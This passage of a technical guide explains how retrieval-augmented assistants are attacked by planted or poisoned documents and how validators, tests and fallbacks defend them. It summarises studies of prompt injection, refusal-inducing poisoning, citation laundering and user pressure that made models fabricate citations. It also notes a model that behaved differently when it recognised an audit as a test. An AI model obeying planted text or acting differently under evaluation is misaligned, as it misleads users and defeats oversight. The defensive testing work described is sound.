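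The final step, removing the most influential document, can also remove a correct source. If the assistant correctly answers "60 days" from the lease but cites the handbook by mistake, the system would flag the answer, remove the lease as the most influential document, and try again with only the handbook and the guide, which says 30 days. In Guo's tests, removing the most influential document restored the correct answer in about 40% of flagged cases and did not lower accuracy when there was no attack. Even so, a system that uses source deletion should probably flag answers without automatically removing documents.

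The method transferred poorly to other models because it assumes that an honest citation usually names the most influential document, which is often untrue for some models. A threshold of zero worked for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but the threshold came out at 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B, which was too high to catch any laundering. Setting it to zero for these models produced false-positive rates of 28% to 45%. The method gives the least protection to users of these models, who have more citations to rely on because the models cite readily.

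An attacker who knows about the test can also plan for it. When Guo designed the planted text to make the trusted document more influential, the laundering rate rose from 13% to 21% without the defence and from 7% to 12% with it.

Source deletion also adds one extra run for each retrieved document, and it needs the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) note in *Cited but Unused* that closed frontier models don't provide these probabilities.

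### Sources that the model cited but didn't use

A model may also answer from memory and then cite a document it didn't use. Abbas and colleagues measured how often six small open-weight models did this. They took facts, mostly years, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replaced them in the passages with false values, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original value had relied on memory.

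The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. It generally rose with size among the five Qwen models. It also depended on how far the researchers moved the year. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved the year by two to five years and 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation whether the model had used the source.

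Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect claims a model had made from memory by using an entailment model, a small model that judges whether one text implies another, but it did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so there is no mismatch for a support check to detect.

That explanation is good for ordinary use but doesn't fit their experiment. They had removed the original value from every passage, so the sources contradicted the claims the model made from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for such claims contained the stated value, compared with 96.5% of those cited for the other claims. The entailment model received these passages and failed to detect the contradiction. A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

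Removing one passage at a time didn't identify claims from the model's memory well either. Abbas and colleagues found that the resulting score ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages only 54–67% of the time, where 50% is chance. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 79%. But claims from memory were uncommon, so most flags would still have been wrong on every model.

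In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the altered value, the value it had learned in training, and a warning that the source looked wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never gave such warnings. These warnings are useful for public facts but not for private details such as the terms of one tenant's lease.

If a tenant's lease specifies 60 days, it hardly matters to her whether the assistant took that figure from the lease or from a general idea of how leases work. It matters more to whoever builds the assistant, because a model that relies on memory will be wrong whenever a lease is unusual.

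### When the source itself is false

If the assistant answers "30 days" and cites the guide, the citation should pass both a support check and a source-deletion test, because the guide supports the answer and caused it.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, tested how often models include misleading documents in their summaries. In each of 60 scenarios, a model doing research for a user found such a document and had to decide whether to include it. The scenarios covered charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products.

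The 19 models relayed 88.6% of the documents on average. The rate ranged from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for three other models, and larger models were not reliably better. The models relayed 99.5% of the fake charities, compared with 75.0% of the health documents and 71.4% of the finance documents.

Schlichtkrull then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. With both, the rate fell to between 0% and 31.7%. The note about the source helped more than the refutation in all 19 models. These results depend on correct warnings, which somebody has to produce, and Schlichtkrull cites work in which the best automated fact-checkers got only 60–65% of real claims right. Because all the documents were misleading, the test doesn't measure how often a mistaken warning would make a model discard a good source. The models are also more than a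 year old.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on complete research reports, using newer models. They ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks with three models each. None of the reports reached the chosen false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

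Most of the tests used three planted documents that looked like research papers from prestigious institutions. Changing the institutions to obscure ones lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%, and presenting the same conclusion as social media posts lowered it to 37.5%. The documents' position in the search results had almost no effect, but their timing had a large effect. The rate was 40.5% when the documents were there from the start and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, leaving it little time to find evidence against them.

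Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. The rate fell to 8% with obscure institutions. The researchers supplied these documents as files, so the results don't show whether Gemini would have found them on the web.

Before the experiment, five models with web search had judged every planted document misleading. The researchers had discarded or rewritten any document that even one model accepted. Three of those five models later ran the agents and adopted the false conclusions. A model can apparently recognise a false document when that is its only task and still rely on it while writing a report.

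An outsider may be able to reach such a system without publishing a new page. Zhang and colleagues found that deep-research agents repeatedly retrieve the same user-written pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a topic. Such pages made up 17–23% of the URLs that three open-source agents retrieved and 12.1% of Gemini's citations.

The 13-word attack's reported success rate of 38–51% may overstate how often it worked. The abstract presents the rate as a share of all reports, but the introduction limits it to runs in which the search engine returned the altered summary of the page, which happened 57–76% of the time. If the introduction is correct, the attack affected between 22% and 39% of all reports. In a separate test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound in 10% of reports. Excluding user-written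 pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple filters didn't reliably detect the planted text.

The letting company's task is easier than open-ended research because the company knows which document is authoritative. Its code already records that nobody knows who can edit the guide, so the company can attach that warning whenever it passes the guide to the model. For questions about a tenant's own contract, it can also accept only citations to the signed lease. It would then reject an answer of "30 days" that cited the guide, even if the guide fully supported that answer.

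## What the system does when a check fails

When the validator can't find the 30-day clause in the lease, the program still has to show the tenant something. A blank screen would keep her from seeing the wrong figure, but she still wouldn't know when to give notice.

### Five responses

| Response | What it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the whole answer | Answers that depend on a single fact, or where an error is costly | The reader learns nothing |
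| Drop the failed claim | Lists of separate facts | The remaining text misleads |
| Show a marked gap | Readers who can look up the missing part | The reader guesses |
| Retry a fixed number of times | Timeouts and formatting errors | A wrong answer gets more chances to pass |
| Send it to a person | Costly or disputed cases that code can't settle | Delay and extra work |

Withholding the answer suits the tenant's question because the answer contains nothing but the notice period. The program can still show her the lease, with no text from the model.

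Dropping a claim that fails its check works for a list of cleaning duties, where each item makes sense alone, but it is dangerous when one sentence qualifies another. For example, an answer might say that the company returns deposits within two weeks, and then that it first deducts the cost of cleaning. If only the second sentence fails, dropping it leaves a promise that the company never made.

A marked gap at least lets the tenant see that something is missing. Code should fill the gap with a fixed message that leaves out the failed text, because a message like "we could not verify that the notice period is 30 days" still shows the tenant the unverified figure.

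Retries suit accidental faults. The photonics assistant that Bhavsar and colleagues built uses a rigid output format, so code can detect a malformed reply and ask for another. If a citation check fails, the assistant tries once more or declines to answer. A separate loop searches for more evidence while the model's confidence is low. It stops after five attempts, and the assistant tells the user that it couldn't reach high confidence. The assistant can save its answers, including those with this disclaimer, to the collection it searches for later questions. This is risky, and output that failed a check should never be saved there as a source.

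Retrying is also risky if the guide is still in the input, because the model may repeat its mistake and the checker may miss it this time. If a support check catches 90% of misdirected citations and the model produces one on each of three attempts, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, assuming the checker's misses are independent. An exact search doesn't have this weakness, since "30" never matches "60". But a model told that its quotation failed may repeat the figure without quotation marks, so the rule that every number needs a supporting quotation should apply to retries too.

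Sending the answer to a person works only if that person has real authority over it. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for drafting research papers in which a named author must approve each section, approve it with small changes, return it or reject it. Comments from a second model are only advice. At the letting company, the reviewer should see the disputed sentence next to the lease.

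### Checks that don't finish

A program can easily treat a check that timed out as one that passed. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, 2024 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes a filter for harmful content that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it. The response has the usual status code for success, and only an error message in one field shows that the filter didn't run. A customer's program that reads only the status code would release the text. A support check that calls a second model over a network can fail in the same way.

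To prevent this, the program can mark every answer "not checked" at the start and change the status to "passed" only after every required check passes. A crash then leaves the answer blocked, even if the programmer didn't anticipate it. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) describes a category that OWASP added to its 2025 list for mistakes of this kind, in which a program fails to prevent or notice an unusual condition, or responds badly to it.

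Output that the parser can't read also counts as a failure. An answer that stops at the model's length limit fails too, even if the part that arrived is well formed, because the missing part may contain an exception. Many chat services stream words as the model generates them, so a validator can't withhold a sentence that the tenant has already read. The program has to hold the text back until the checks finish, or release it one checked claim at a time.

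Missing sources are the easiest failure to overlook. When Bhavsar and colleagues' software can't parse a document, it marks the file for manual repair. If a paper is behind a paywall, the software stores only the abstract. Curators receive a daily list of these files and papers.

If the tenant's lease was never added to the collection, an answer that quotes the guide accurately will still pass every check. For questions about a tenant's contract, the program should therefore treat a missing lease as a failure before the model writes anything.

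### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

Many systems state their citation rules only in the prompt. Jha and colleagues tested this approach with two older OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2. The models had to review the literature on six subtopics using four real papers. Two subtopics were traps that none of the papers covered, but the models were told to include a citation for every subtopic.

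When the prompt let the models cite any literature they knew, gpt-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. The weaker gpt-4o-mini fabricated none, but it wrote about all its trap subtopics without citing anything. Neither model pointed out a gap. When the prompt instead restricted the models to the four papers and told them to mark gaps, they fabricated none of their 168 citations and marked 88 of the 90 trap subtopics as gaps. The two prompts differed in several ways, so permission to leave a gap may have helped as much as the ban on outside sources.

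Jha and colleagues then tried to break the rule in two ways. In one test, they planted a note among the supplied papers that falsely claimed the restriction no longer applied. In the other, the user replied to the finished draft, citing a journal editor's authority to insist that the model replace its marked gaps with citations. They counted it as a breach if, on a trap subtopic, the model fabricated a citation or cited a source outside the four papers.

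| Model | Source of the pressure | Breaches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Planted note | 0 of 36 | 0–10% |
| gpt-4o-mini | User citing an editor | 26 of 36 (72%) | 56–84% |
| gpt-5.2 | Planted note | 0 of 24 | 0–14% |
| gpt-5.2 | User citing an editor | 2 of 24 (8%) | 2–26% |

Neither model broke the rule without an attack. Under pressure from the user, gpt-5.2 usually asked for at least one suitable paper per missing subtopic, as a builder would want. Most of gpt-4o-mini's breaches in that test involved real papers from outside the permitted set, and only four of its citations were fabricated.

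The 72% reflects pressure from the user, not from hostile documents. The planted note failed every time, but it was one fixed text, and the intervals are consistent with a success rate of up to 10% or 14%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 36 traps came from 18 drafts on only three topics, and two traps in the same draft are unlikely to be independent. Jha and colleagues call these results preliminary.

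The prompted rules also failed on other tasks that involved no attacker. When asked for figures missing from a small invented dataset, gpt-4o-mini made up a number in 16 of 60 cases despite a rule against it, while gpt-5.2 never did. When told to polish cautious paragraphs without strengthening the claims, gpt-4o-mini strengthened them in 19 of 30 revisions and gpt-5.2 in 9 of 15. Without that rule, the models strengthened the claims in every revision.

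The study's scoring program shows how a rule enforced by code would work, although the study did not test one. The program extracted the identifier of every cited paper and checked it against the four permitted ones. If it had run before anyone saw the draft, it could have blocked every citation to a paper outside that set, regardless of any appeal to an editor. Jha and colleagues conclude that their rules need enforcement outside the prompt.

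The letting company should still put its rules in the prompt, because a model that usually follows them produces fewer answers for the code to block.

### Why the model's confidence is a poor trigger

A builder might try to save effort by checking only the answers the model seems unsure about. Yao and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard on models that sorted news articles into four topics. They planted text in the articles to make the models choose a particular wrong topic. The safeguard raised an alarm when the probability a model gave its chosen topic fell below a threshold, which they set so that about 5% of normal articles would trigger the alarm.

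Confidence worked well by one common measure, since a randomly chosen wrong answer caused by planted text had lower confidence than a randomly chosen normal answer 92–93% of the time. But on three general language models, the alarm missed 36–73% of the wrong answers caused by a simple planted note, and 95–100% when the note also included a claim of certainty.

Most normal answers are almost certain, so an alarm that rarely flags them can react only to very low confidence. In one case, gpt-6-luna filed a sports article under world news with a probability of 0.73. This didn't trigger the alarm because the thresholds for the three models were between 0.62 and 0.72. The share of missed attacks also depended on which normal articles were used to set the threshold. With different random sets of 100, it ranged mostly from 24% to 64% for gpt-6-luna.

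Asking a general model for a second opinion didn't help much. When the note claimed certainty, a second model chose the same wrong topic for 99–100% of the affected articles, and the original model did so every time Yao and colleagues asked it a reworded question. A small specialised classifier, Jev 1.14, was more useful. Combined with the confidence alarm, it let through only 22 of 192 wrong answers on one model and 23 of 193 on another. On gpt-6-luna, however, the classifier disagreed with too many normal answers to meet the 5% limit.

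Yao and colleagues also cite two similar studies. In one, a system acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, but 13.8% of attacked requests still led to a wrong action. In the other, sending the least certain 10% of decisions to a reviewer reduced the share of attacks that got through from 60% to 54%.

These experiments all measured confidence in a label or a decision, and confidence in a cited answer might behave differently. But the letting company has no reason to rely on a score that planted text can raise. Low confidence could still help staff decide which answers to review first, though even that may fail. On film reviews, when the note claimed certainty, confidence scores picked out two models' wrong answers no better than chance.

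### The cost of blocking correct answers

Suppose an answer contains *n* accurate quotations, and each one passes the check with probability *p*. If the checks are independent and a single failure blocks the whole answer, then

share of answers released = *p*ⁿ

| Quotations in the answer | Each passes 99% of the time | Each passes 95% of the time | Each passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
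| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |
| 6 | 94% | 74% | 26% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |

A check that wrongly rejects 5% of accurate quotations blocks about a quarter of answers that contain six of them. To release 95% of those answers, the check would have to accept 99.1% of accurate quotations.

Failures often occur together, since one bad scan can spoil every quotation from a document. If each answer has six quotations that each pass 95% of the time, the share of answers released could range from 70%, if no answer has more than one failure, to 95%, if all six quotations always fail together.

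A small change to the matching rules can therefore have a large effect. In the veterinary study by Kartáč and colleagues, allowing for ellipses raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 80.2% to 94.5%. For answers with six quotations, this would raise the share released from 27% to 71%. Support checks would withhold more answers than this looser matching. Even at the lowest false rejection rate that Leung and colleagues found, 18.3%, the system would release only 30% of answers with six correct citations.

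At the letting company, this would make tenants complain and call the office more often, and somebody would soon suggest relaxing the check. MITRE blames this kind of pressure for systems that fail open. Saltzer and Schroeder welcomed such complaints because they expose mistakes. But tenants complain about the refusals they notice, and nobody reports a false quotation that a looser check let through, at least until it has cost someone a month's rent.

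The company has better options than lowering the similarity threshold or turning the check off on busy days. It can ask for one quotation per answer instead of six, or have code copy the quotations. It can fix a specific cause of false rejections, such as curly apostrophes, and confirm that the check still rejects the altered 30-day clause. Where claims don't depend on one another, it can also block only the ones that fail. An answer with six accurate quotations would then keep an average of 5.7 of them at a 95% pass rate and 4.8 at 80%.

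### Refusals as the attacker's goal

The main objection to failing closed is that an attacker may want the system to refuse. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries and an employee who wants questions about customer complaints to go unanswered. An attack that causes a refusal is also harder to notice than one that causes a wrong answer, because a refusal contains nothing to fact-check and models often refuse for ordinary reasons.

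In one study, an attacker added a single document to a large collection to stop a RAG system from answering one chosen question. The system retrieved five documents per question, and the attacker could not change the other four. On six small open models, these documents blocked answers to 28–73% of the questions that the system had answered before. The attacker needed to know the exact question and to query the system repeatedly while preparing each document.

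Documents prepared for one model rarely worked on another. They blocked at most 19% of questions on the other small models and 13% on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shafran and colleagues prepared documents specifically for three larger models, those documents blocked between one and three questions out of ten. All of these models are now out of date.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a model's safety training to make it refuse harmless questions. The attackers plant text that leads the model to treat those questions as dangerous. On eight models from 2023 and 2024, the success rate ranged from 25% to 97% when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. Even without an attack, the system had failed to answer 43% of the questions in one dataset, so its operator might not have noticed the extra refusals.

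In both studies the model itself refused, and neither system had an output validator. A validator gives attackers another way to cause a refusal, because blocking a bad answer leaves the user's question unanswered. Blocking the answer stops an attacker who wants the tenant to read "30 days", but still helps a competitor who only wants the assistant to look useless. For a notice period, a refusal is still much better than a wrong figure, since the tenant can check her lease or call the office. The problem is more serious when leaving out information is itself harmful. For example, a lawyer searching thousands of documents may never learn that the assistant omitted an important one.

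Some defences reduce the problem without solving it. Retrieving ten documents instead of three lowered the rate of blocked questions from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B. SecAlign training reduced the success rate of Shafran and colleagues' main attack to 5–20% in a 20-question test, while StruQ training often made the attack more successful. But SecAlign can also cause refusals, as it did with harmless texts about security.

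### Answering without the hostile document

When a check fails, a system can set aside the document that caused the failure and answer from the rest, rather than give a bad answer or none. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) selects a set of documents that agree with one another, taking into account how reliable each source is. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples many subsets of the retrieved texts and combines them to limit the influence of any single one. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document shifts the internal activity of a separate model, then discards the outliers.

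The mathematical guarantees of these methods depend on assumptions. Quan and colleagues assume that most of the retrieved documents are benign and that the hostile ones look different to the separate model. Neither assumption is certain to hold in the lease example, where only two of the three documents mention a notice period, and they disagree. If the retriever had found four guides that all gave a notice period of 30 days, the lease would have been the outlier, and a method that follows the majority could have discarded the only correct document.

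The letting company can use its record of who is able to write to each document instead:

1. When a check fails, block the answer and keep a copy.
2. Remove every document that anyone at all can edit, which here means the guide.
3. Ask the model again with the remaining documents, and run every check again.
4. If the new answer passes, show it. If not, show the tenant her lease and send the question to a member of staff.

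The code should not simply remove the document that the failed answer cited. If the assistant attributes an attacker's false 30-day clause to the lease, the failed citation points to the lease, and removing it would discard the real terms while leaving the attacker's text in place.

A reviewer then has to find out what went wrong. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, treats tracing a bad answer back to the responsible document as a separate stage of defence. Tracing requires a log of the question, the version of every retrieved document, the model's full output, the check that failed and the number of attempts. The reviewer can then rerun the question without each suspect document in turn.

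If the system stops answering a question soon after a new document arrives, that is a better sign of an attack than a document that causes refusals on many questions. Looking only for widespread refusals would miss documents like those Shafran and colleagues planted, which turned up only for their target question. To catch these changes, the company could keep a list of common questions and ask them again each night.

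Counting refusals can miss attacks too. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planted text that makes a model give a fluent but useless answer. On one set of questions, it succeeded 82–92% of the time on three older models without causing any explicit refusals. Such an answer may contain no false quotation for the validator to find, so staff should also read a random sample of the answers that passed. If they use a model to summarise the log, they should treat the log as untrusted, because it contains the hostile text.

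## Testing a system, and how results differ between model families

The letting company has to measure for itself how often its assistant gives a tenant the wrong notice period, by comparing the assistant's answers with and without planted text.

### Running each question twice

The company can build its test from real tenant questions that staff know the answers to. For each question, it needs two versions of the same document, identical except for the hostile text planted in one. Both belong in a separate test collection, so that no tenant receives an answer based on the hostile version.

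1. Ask the question with the clean guide in the collection and again with the hostile guide. Keep the model, prompt, settings and other documents the same.
2. Log which documents reached the model. If the retriever didn't return the hostile guide, the run says nothing about how the model handles it.
3. Save the model's full output before the validator sees it, and have somebody mark whether the answer, citations and quotations are right.
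4. Save what the validator released as a separate record.
5. On the clean runs, count the correct answers that the validator blocked.
6. Repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the prompt or the matching rules.

The hostile guide should come in several versions, because a false sentence, a command and a claim that staff have checked the text can each cause a different failure. Suppose the company tries one of them on 100 questions and gets these invented results:

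| Result | Clean guide | Hostile guide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, released | 91 | 80 |
| Correct answer, blocked | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, blocked | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong answer, released | 1 | 2 |

The false rejection rate is 5 out of 96, or 5.2%. The model gave 4 wrong answers with the clean guide and 15 with the hostile one. The validator blocked 3 of the 4 and 13 of the 15, so tenants would have seen one wrong answer with the clean guide and two with the hostile one. If the company had recorded only what tenants would see, it might have concluded that the planted text had no effect. If somebody relaxed the matching rules, tenants would start to receive the 13 blocked answers.

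A model can also answer the same question differently when asked again, so testers should run some clean questions twice to measure this noise. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) did this in *Same Facts, Different Decision* with Jev, a model that returns only decisions. Asking again turned 1.4% of its correct decisions into wrong ones, and so did adding a neutral note. An attack that changed 1.4% of decisions therefore could not have been distinguished from noise.

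The planted text should also sit in a document that looks real. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so a good result on an obviously artificial page could overstate how well a model resists hostile instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and acted on that, in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Those audits covered the model's general conduct, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

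### Comparing pairs

Running both versions of each question allows a paired comparison, based only on the questions the model got right with one version and wrong with the other. In the example, suppose the model was right both times on 84 questions, wrong both times on 3, wrong only with the hostile guide on 12, and wrong only with the clean guide on 1. The evidence about the attack would come from the 13 questions in the last two groups.

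If the planted text had no effect, each of the 13 would be equally likely to have gone wrong with either guide, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³ = 0.34%

so chance is a poor explanation. This is called a sign test, and Wang and colleagues used it to compare versions of their attack on the same cases. Giving the clean and hostile guides different sets of questions would need more trials to show the same effect, because one set might simply be harder.

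The same method works for comparing two models or two prompts. The company would look only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

### Zero failures in 50 trials

A builder who runs 50 attacks and sees no failures will be tempted to report a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 7.1%, that chance is still 2.5% for 50 trials. A 95% interval conventionally leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.025:

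upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

| Trials, none of them failures | The true failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 2 | 84.2% |
| 10 | 30.8% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 370 | 1.0% |

At a rate of 7.1%, about one in 14 tenants who got an answer based on the hostile guide would have received a wrong one. The company needs about 370 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%.

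The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the company cares about. Fifty runs of one question with one hostile guide measure how often that question fails with that guide, and a different wording might fail every time. A builder learns more from testing fifty questions, each with several guides, than from repeating the same trial hundreds of times, but the result still covers only the attacks in the test. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

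### When a model resists and the answer still changes

The attack success rate measures how often the attacker's intended output appears, so it can miss changes that the attacker didn't intend. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) reports a large unintended change.

Paeng gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the best two products. Four described the target, a little-known pair made by Edifier, and Paeng edited one of these four to include an instruction to recommend it. In other versions, that document contained persuasive wording without an instruction, or both in a text about three times as long. The table shows how often the models chose the target as one of the two.

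| Model | Trials per version | Original documents | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Both, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The planted instruction more than doubled how often GPT-4o-mini recommended the target, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 54% to 8%. The planted text therefore changed the advice a shopper would get from Opus, even though the usual measure would count Opus as having resisted the attack because it rarely did what the instruction demanded. Neither Opus nor Sonnet explicitly refused in any reply. In the version that combined everything, Opus mostly replaced the target with better-known brands.

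Opus seems to have discounted the brand's three unaltered documents as well as the altered one. When Paeng removed the altered document, Opus still recommended the target in 28% of trials, compared with none of 50 when the document was present with all its added text. The evidence for Sonnet is weaker. Removing the document lowered its recommendation rate to 8%, the same as with the instruction present, so Sonnet may have disregarded only that one review.

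Paeng suggests that the model treats the whole brand as less trustworthy, but acknowledges that a simpler reaction to certain keywords would produce the same results. The combined text also reduced Opus's recommendations of Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42%. Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance with 50 trials. Paeng calculates that reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 160 trials per version. All the experiments used one type of product and one language, and the models received the documents directly, without a retriever.

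The results aren't consistent within model families either. The combined text raised the target's rate in all four GPT models that Paeng tested, including from 24% to 90% in GPT-5.4. But it also raised the rate in Claude Haiku 4.5, so a builder who predicted one Claude model's behavior from another's would have been wrong.

Paeng points out that someone could use this effect against a competitor by planting an instruction in a document about the competitor's product. Nobody has shown this working in a live system. For the letting company, the equivalent would be an outsider's text in the handbook that made the assistant stop using the handbook. A test that looked only for "30 days" would miss that, so the company should also compare the full answers and cited sources from the hostile and clean runs.

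A test should count replies in the wrong format separately. With the combined text, 14 of Sonnet's 64 replies didn't contain a readable ranking, compared with 3 of 53 with the original documents. Paeng added runs until each condition had 50 usable replies, which is reasonable for a study of recommendations, but in a working system each unreadable reply would have left a user without an answer.

### Two surveys with very few runs

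Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested consumer AI assistants on 10 and 11 June 2026. The testers built a review page for earbuds that don't exist, with a hidden instruction to praise the product and add a unique tag to the answer. The page also contained a visible, unsupported claim that the battery failed after about three months. The testers gave each assistant its own copy of the page and asked what a buyer should know.

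Mistral's assistant praised the product and added the tag. Claude, Grok and Kimi told the user about the planted text. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the battery claim as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek repeated it with a warning that it was unverified. Gemini, Qwen and ERNIE therefore passed on the unsupported claim as fact even though they ignored the hidden command. The battery claim is more like the false sentence in the guide than the hidden command is.

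The report gives an obedience rate of one in twelve, but only nine assistants fetched the page, according to the server's log. ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI never received the instruction, so they can't count as having resisted it. Copilot and Meta AI answered anyway, though Copilot's answer was about a different product. Perplexity fetched the page twice and said both times that it could not retrieve it, yet its suggested follow-up questions contained the battery claim, which is another reason to rely on the retriever's log.

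Eleven of the assistants had one run each. By the formula above, one run without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of 97.5%. The test shows that at least one popular assistant could still follow an undisguised command, but its results can't be used to rank the other eight.

In *The Confidence Vulnerability*, Phan (2026) tested a wider range of systems, with 17 configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as extended thinking. Phan uploaded invented medical papers containing instructions to leave the authors' conflicts of interest out of any summary, then asked for a summary through the ordinary web and phone apps.

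Twelve of the 17 models followed the instruction. The five that didn't were not consistently newer or more capable. ChatGPT o3, a model built for reasoning, left out the conflicts in both papers, while the fast and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview disclosed them in only one.

Some conditions had only two runs, and two failures in two runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. Two ChatGPT models disclosed the conflicts in a single early run, but neither did so consistently when Phan tested them again. Material from other work in the same project also leaked into some of the OpenAI sessions, so test runs should start from a fresh session with no memory.

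A follow-up of about 251 runs on five models is more reliable, though still small. When Phan asked how trustworthy the paper was instead of asking for a summary, three models that had followed the instruction gave a good assessment in 39 of 40 runs. But the weakest model judged the invented papers trustworthy in all 11 runs. Changing the question can help a model use an ability it has, but a builder would have to test whether the model has that ability. Adding "safely" to the summary request made the results worse in four models.

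### Results in system cards

Developers run far larger tests and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers don't all measure the same thing, so these results are hard to compare across model families.

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's update of 3 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives much higher failure rates for instructions hidden in material that an agent processes, which is the relevant case for a RAG system. Sol failed on 3.77% of these attacks, and the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94%.

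Anthropic breaks down its results by task. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card, lists these attack success rates. The computer control column shows the rates for a single attempt with extended thinking on.

| Model | Controlling a computer | Browsing, no added safeguards | Browsing, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |
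| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |

The gap between two Claude models released a couple of months apart is larger than any gap between GPT-5.6 models. Most of Opus 4.6's protection while browsing came from safeguards outside the model, and a company that connects to a model directly may not get the same safeguards.

The number of attempts matters as much. VentureBeat reported that the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards and 57.1% with them, while all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding task. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, more than 90% of attacks would have succeeded within 12 attempts. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, so one cannot calculate the rate for many attempts from the rate for one, or the reverse.

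Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models without absolute attack rates, according to VentureBeat, which rules out even a rough comparison.

OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.43% don't show that Claude is safer than GPT, because the attacks, tasks, safeguards and numbers of attempts all differ. Comparisons over time can fail for the same reason. For example, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. There are also newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a newer section on prompt injection in agents in Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. A builder should start from the card for the exact model in use.

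These tests mostly measure whether an attacker can take over an agent. A model that refuses an injected instruction to email a stranger might still repeat a notice period that an attacker planted in a retrieved document. System cards can help the letting company choose which models to test, but it still has to test them with its own questions about leases.

### Prompt defences depend on the model

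Rules in the prompt are the easiest defence to add, and builders often copy them from one system to another. Paeng tried four additions to the prompt while the planted instruction was present. The figures are again the share of trials in which the target reached the top two.

| Added to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| A general warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
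| A warning about planted instructions | 20% | 6% |
| The same warning and a list of criteria for judging earbuds | 34% | 6% |
| The list of criteria only | 36% | 22% |

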